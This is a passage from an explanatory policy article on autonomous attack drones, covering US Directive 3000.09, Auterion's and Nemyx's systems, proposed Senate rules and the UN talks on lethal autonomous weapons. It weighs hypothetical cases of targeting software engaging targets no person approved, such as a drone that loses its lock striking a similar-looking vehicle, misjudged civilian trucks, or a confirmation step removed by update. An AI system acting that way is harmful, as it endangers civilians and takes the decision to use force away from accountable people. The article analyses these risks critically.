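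Armies reply that the person who sends a weapon remains responsible for it. The British Army team that experimented with swarms compared directing a swarm to giving orders to a soldier, with clear rules on what it may do. But unlike a soldier, a drone that breaks those rules cannot stand trial. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. If drones had attacked the pickups without human approval, the blame might have fallen on the commander who launched them, the developers who trained the software or the officials who accepted it. Even if investigators can read the code, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, they may still disagree about who is at fault.

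Stop Killer Robots objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to objects, "numbers to be processed". PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that has spoken for the campaign in Geneva, calls this digital dehumanisation in *Machines should not decide on life and death*. The obvious reply is that killing in war is often impersonal already. An artillery crew may never see the people it hits, and a drone pilot may see only a few grey pixels.

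A pilot can at least try to interpret what the camera shows. Ramos describes a child crouching by a road who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software trained only to detect people might produce the same result in all four cases. The objection is therefore strongest against drones that target individuals and weaker against those that attack tanks, although tanks have crews. Auterion's demonstrations in Florida, Hawaii and Maryland used vehicles or inflatable copies of them as targets, but a target lock can also follow a person.

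## Where US Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks draw the line

Critics fear that armies could hand targeting to software without requiring a person to approve the last step. The US military normally requires that approval. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, defines autonomous weapons and states who must approve them. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

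The directive binds only the US Department of Defense. Ukrainian units that use Auterion's drones in combat follow their own government's rules, even though the Pentagon paid for 33,000 of Auterion's strike kits. The directive requires foreign sales and transfers to go through the department's usual technology security checks, but it does not govern how Ukraine uses a drone after delivery.

### Who selects the target

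The directive defines a *semi-autonomous weapon system* as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can stop it. These definitions help interpret the claim that people were on the loop in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials. The drones are semi-autonomous if they wait for a commander's confirmation, but autonomous if they attack unless the commander stops them.

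Software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. It can also provide "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets", which fairly describes Auterion's main product. The operator must keep control of the decision about which targets to attack.

Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch. Such a missile can find the target with its own seeker, as long as its users use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. An Auterion operator marks the object itself on the video, so a drone with a target lock fits the definition more easily than some of these missiles.

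An operator can also select a group, but it has to be a particular one, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and not a general class or model of tank. If a person tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone chooses which tank to attack, so it is autonomous.

The Pentagon does not appear to have classified Auterion's products publicly. The entries in this table are inferences from the directive's wording.

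| Case | Classification under the 2023 directive | Senior review before US forces field it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator locks one drone onto a target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A swarm attacks points an operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software proposes a target and a person confirms it | Semi-autonomous, if the army intends to use it only this way | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
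| The same software attacks without confirmation | Autonomous | Yes, with some exceptions, mainly for defence |

A single drone may lose its lock on the target during an attack. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended must break it off or get further input. If the drone has also lost its radio link, it cannot get that input, so it should break off the attack. Attacking a similar-looking vehicle instead would be an unintended engagement, which the directive requires designers to guard against. Auterion's instructions give no procedure for a lost lock, so a US buyer would need to test what the drone does.

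The Nemyx swarm is a straightforward case as long as every drone flies at a target a person marked. Software assigns those targets to individual drones, but the person has already chosen everything the drones may hit.

The directive is harder to apply when the target is a group that moves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. To do so, the drones would have to work out which tanks in the area belonged to the original formation, which is close to choosing targets themselves. Drones locked onto individual vehicles avoid this problem, but a long-range swarm launched before anyone has the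 targets on video could run into it.

Software that proposes targets is the most awkward case because one of the two definitions depends on what people intend the weapon to do, and the other on what it can do. A drone fits both if it can attack without confirmation but the army intends to use it only with confirmation.

A weapon is exempt from senior review if its users do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision. The same drone could therefore be semi-autonomous in one army and autonomous in another, depending on how each intends to use it.

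### Approval by senior officials

Three senior Pentagon officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended and that its design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

The rule also covers modified weapons. If the US Army bought drones that wait for confirmation and later installed an update that removed that step, the new version would need the review. Commanders in the field may not make such a change without that approval. This guards well against autonomy creep within the US military, because identifiable people would have to decide to remove the last check.

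The deputy secretary of defense can, however, waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is when the pressure to remove the check would be greatest. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Tests, exercises and experiments also don't count as fielding, so a company could probably demonstrate an attack without confirmation in a competition like Swarm Forge before any senior review.

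Some defensive weapons are also exempt from the review. To qualify, a weapon must attack only equipment, protect bases, vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and have a supervisor who can stop it. Auterion's interceptor drone does not currently need the exemption because a soldier picks its target. A later launcher that picked out incoming drones by itself to protect a staffed base could be autonomous and still be exempt.

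Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings, deciding to deploy the weapon and then letting it operate autonomously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this.

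The US government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. The drawback is clearest when a commander has three seconds to approve each proposed target, because the drone counts as semi-autonomous even if the commander doesn't examine the target properly. The directive requires training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand, and a tester might well conclude that three seconds is too short. But it sets no minimum time, and semi-autonomous weapons don't go through the review in which senior officials must confirm that people can exercise judgment over a weapon.

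### An update three months late

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update this text within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article from that week, said the new version was still pending and argued that hard-coding human control would do more good than better definitions.

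No updated directive appears to be public as of 5 December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. The Pentagon may have made changes without publishing them. It must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but it could do that privately.

The Pentagon has not waited for the new rules before making plans for drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous warfare to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

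The memorandum gives mixed indications of what the update may contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A drone that keeps flying through jamming is useful because it works when people can't monitor or correct it.

Another clause could affect Auterion more directly. The memorandum calls for contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the US military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An update that added swarming or removed a confirmation step would presumably need that approval. This would give the US government some control over updates to weapons it has already bought, but it would not help other governments.

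The same clause could weaken Auterion's own limits. If US forces came to depend on MC Follow's less cautious mode, which requires a licence, the Pentagon might insist that Auterion could not withdraw it. A confirmation step built into the drone before the sale would conflict less with the clause, because Auterion would not control it afterwards.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) worries that a rushed update will weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warns that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. His questions cover software that only recommends targets, so they apply to systems like Auterion's even when a commander makes the final decision. When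 NOTUS interviewed him the following week, he had received no reply.

Michael Horowitz, whose job was to update the directive under President Biden, is less worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That is partly reasonable, since commanders do not want drones that attack their own troops. But a drone can be reliable against tanks and still misjudge civilian trucks, and an army has less incentive to notice that kind of failure.

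### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could limit the Pentagon's freedom to rewrite the directive by putting parts of it into law. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would do this for the human judgment standard and the existing review process, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and a central register of failures and near misses.

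The records may be the most useful part. If they covered trials, investigators could find out how many targets the Swarm Forge drones proposed in June and whether commanders approved any wrong ones. The white pickups would belong in a register of near misses.

The rule on stopping an attack is harder to reconcile with terminal guidance, because an operator cannot stop a drone that has lost its link. Operators also cannot recall a Javelin missile after launch, and the committee presumably did not mean to outlaw that weapon. The effect on Auterion therefore depends on which weapons the final text covers and whether operators must be able to intervene until impact.

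Liang treats the list of requirements as an attempt to define human judgment, while NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. Both are partly right, because the list is fairly specific about the equipment and information an operator must have, but a commander could have all of it and still approve every target without looking.

The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which it would tell to update the directive and take many of the same issues into account. The rules do not appear to have become law by early December. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. In November, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorisation act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

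### Counting the software as the weapon

With a swarm, it is unclear what the reviewers should review. CSIS argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, although the software that commands them increasingly makes the important decisions. Its *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the term "autonomous weapon system" should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is in a munition or is the software that directs one.

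CSIS doesn't mention Nemyx, but its analysis fairly clearly implies that Nemyx would not be an autonomous weapon while a person marks every target, because assigning drones to targets is different from selecting them. It also implies that Nemyx itself would be an autonomous weapon if it worked with target recognition and attacked without confirmation, whichever company's drones it was flying.

Nemyx has already flown drones from three manufacturers in one demonstration. Reviewers who look at each drone separately may miss the software that controls them all. If they reviewed the software, a change to how Nemyx selects targets would need attention even if none of the drones changed. The directive already covers changes to a weapon's algorithms, so a careful reviewer might examine the software under the existing text, but CSIS's wording would make that review harder to avoid.

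Under the proposal, CSIS writes, any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would come within the directive's scope. That could include programs that merge sensor data or pass on coordinates, which would leave officials less time to review each real autonomous weapon. The definition itself is narrower and better, since it applies only to software that can both select a target and attack it.

### What the UN talks would cover

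The US directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, whose forces are doing the fighting, but a treaty could if they joined it. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a formal group of government experts took over the work in 2017. The talks require consensus, so a single state can block a result.

A draft the experts discussed in November 2024 characterised LAWS as weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. That wording covers software that finds a target and attacks without confirmation. It excludes a drone with a target lock and a swarm sent at marked points, because a person has picked out every target.

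A drone that waits for a commander's approval is again the difficult case. The more natural reading is that the approval is itself an intervention, which keeps the drone outside the definition of a LAWS, though a strict reader could argue that the drone qualifies because its software identifies the target and flies the attack alone. But the draft classified weapons by what they can do, with no exception for what their users intend. A drone whose confirmation step can be switched off might therefore count as a LAWS even in an army that always leaves it on. This would be stricter than the US directive, and it would give Auterion a reason to make the step permanent.

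A weapon would not be illegal just because it counts as a LAWS. In 2022, a group of European states including France and Germany proposed banning only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. Under that approach, a drone that a commander sends to hunt for tanks inside a marked area would probably be legal, subject to conditions.

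The Red Cross has recommended stricter rules since 2021. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restrict all others. Under these rules, Auterion's recognition software could not be used to attack a person without confirmation, but an operator could still put a target lock on someone.

About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Russia has long said that existing law is sufficient. In December 2024, it was one of three states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 166 states supported.

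The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty, but the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 allowed two more years to develop an instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. States could ignore a political declaration without breaking the law, and a treaty would bind only the states that join it, so a ban on drones like the self-targeting Molniya would not apply to Russia without its consent.
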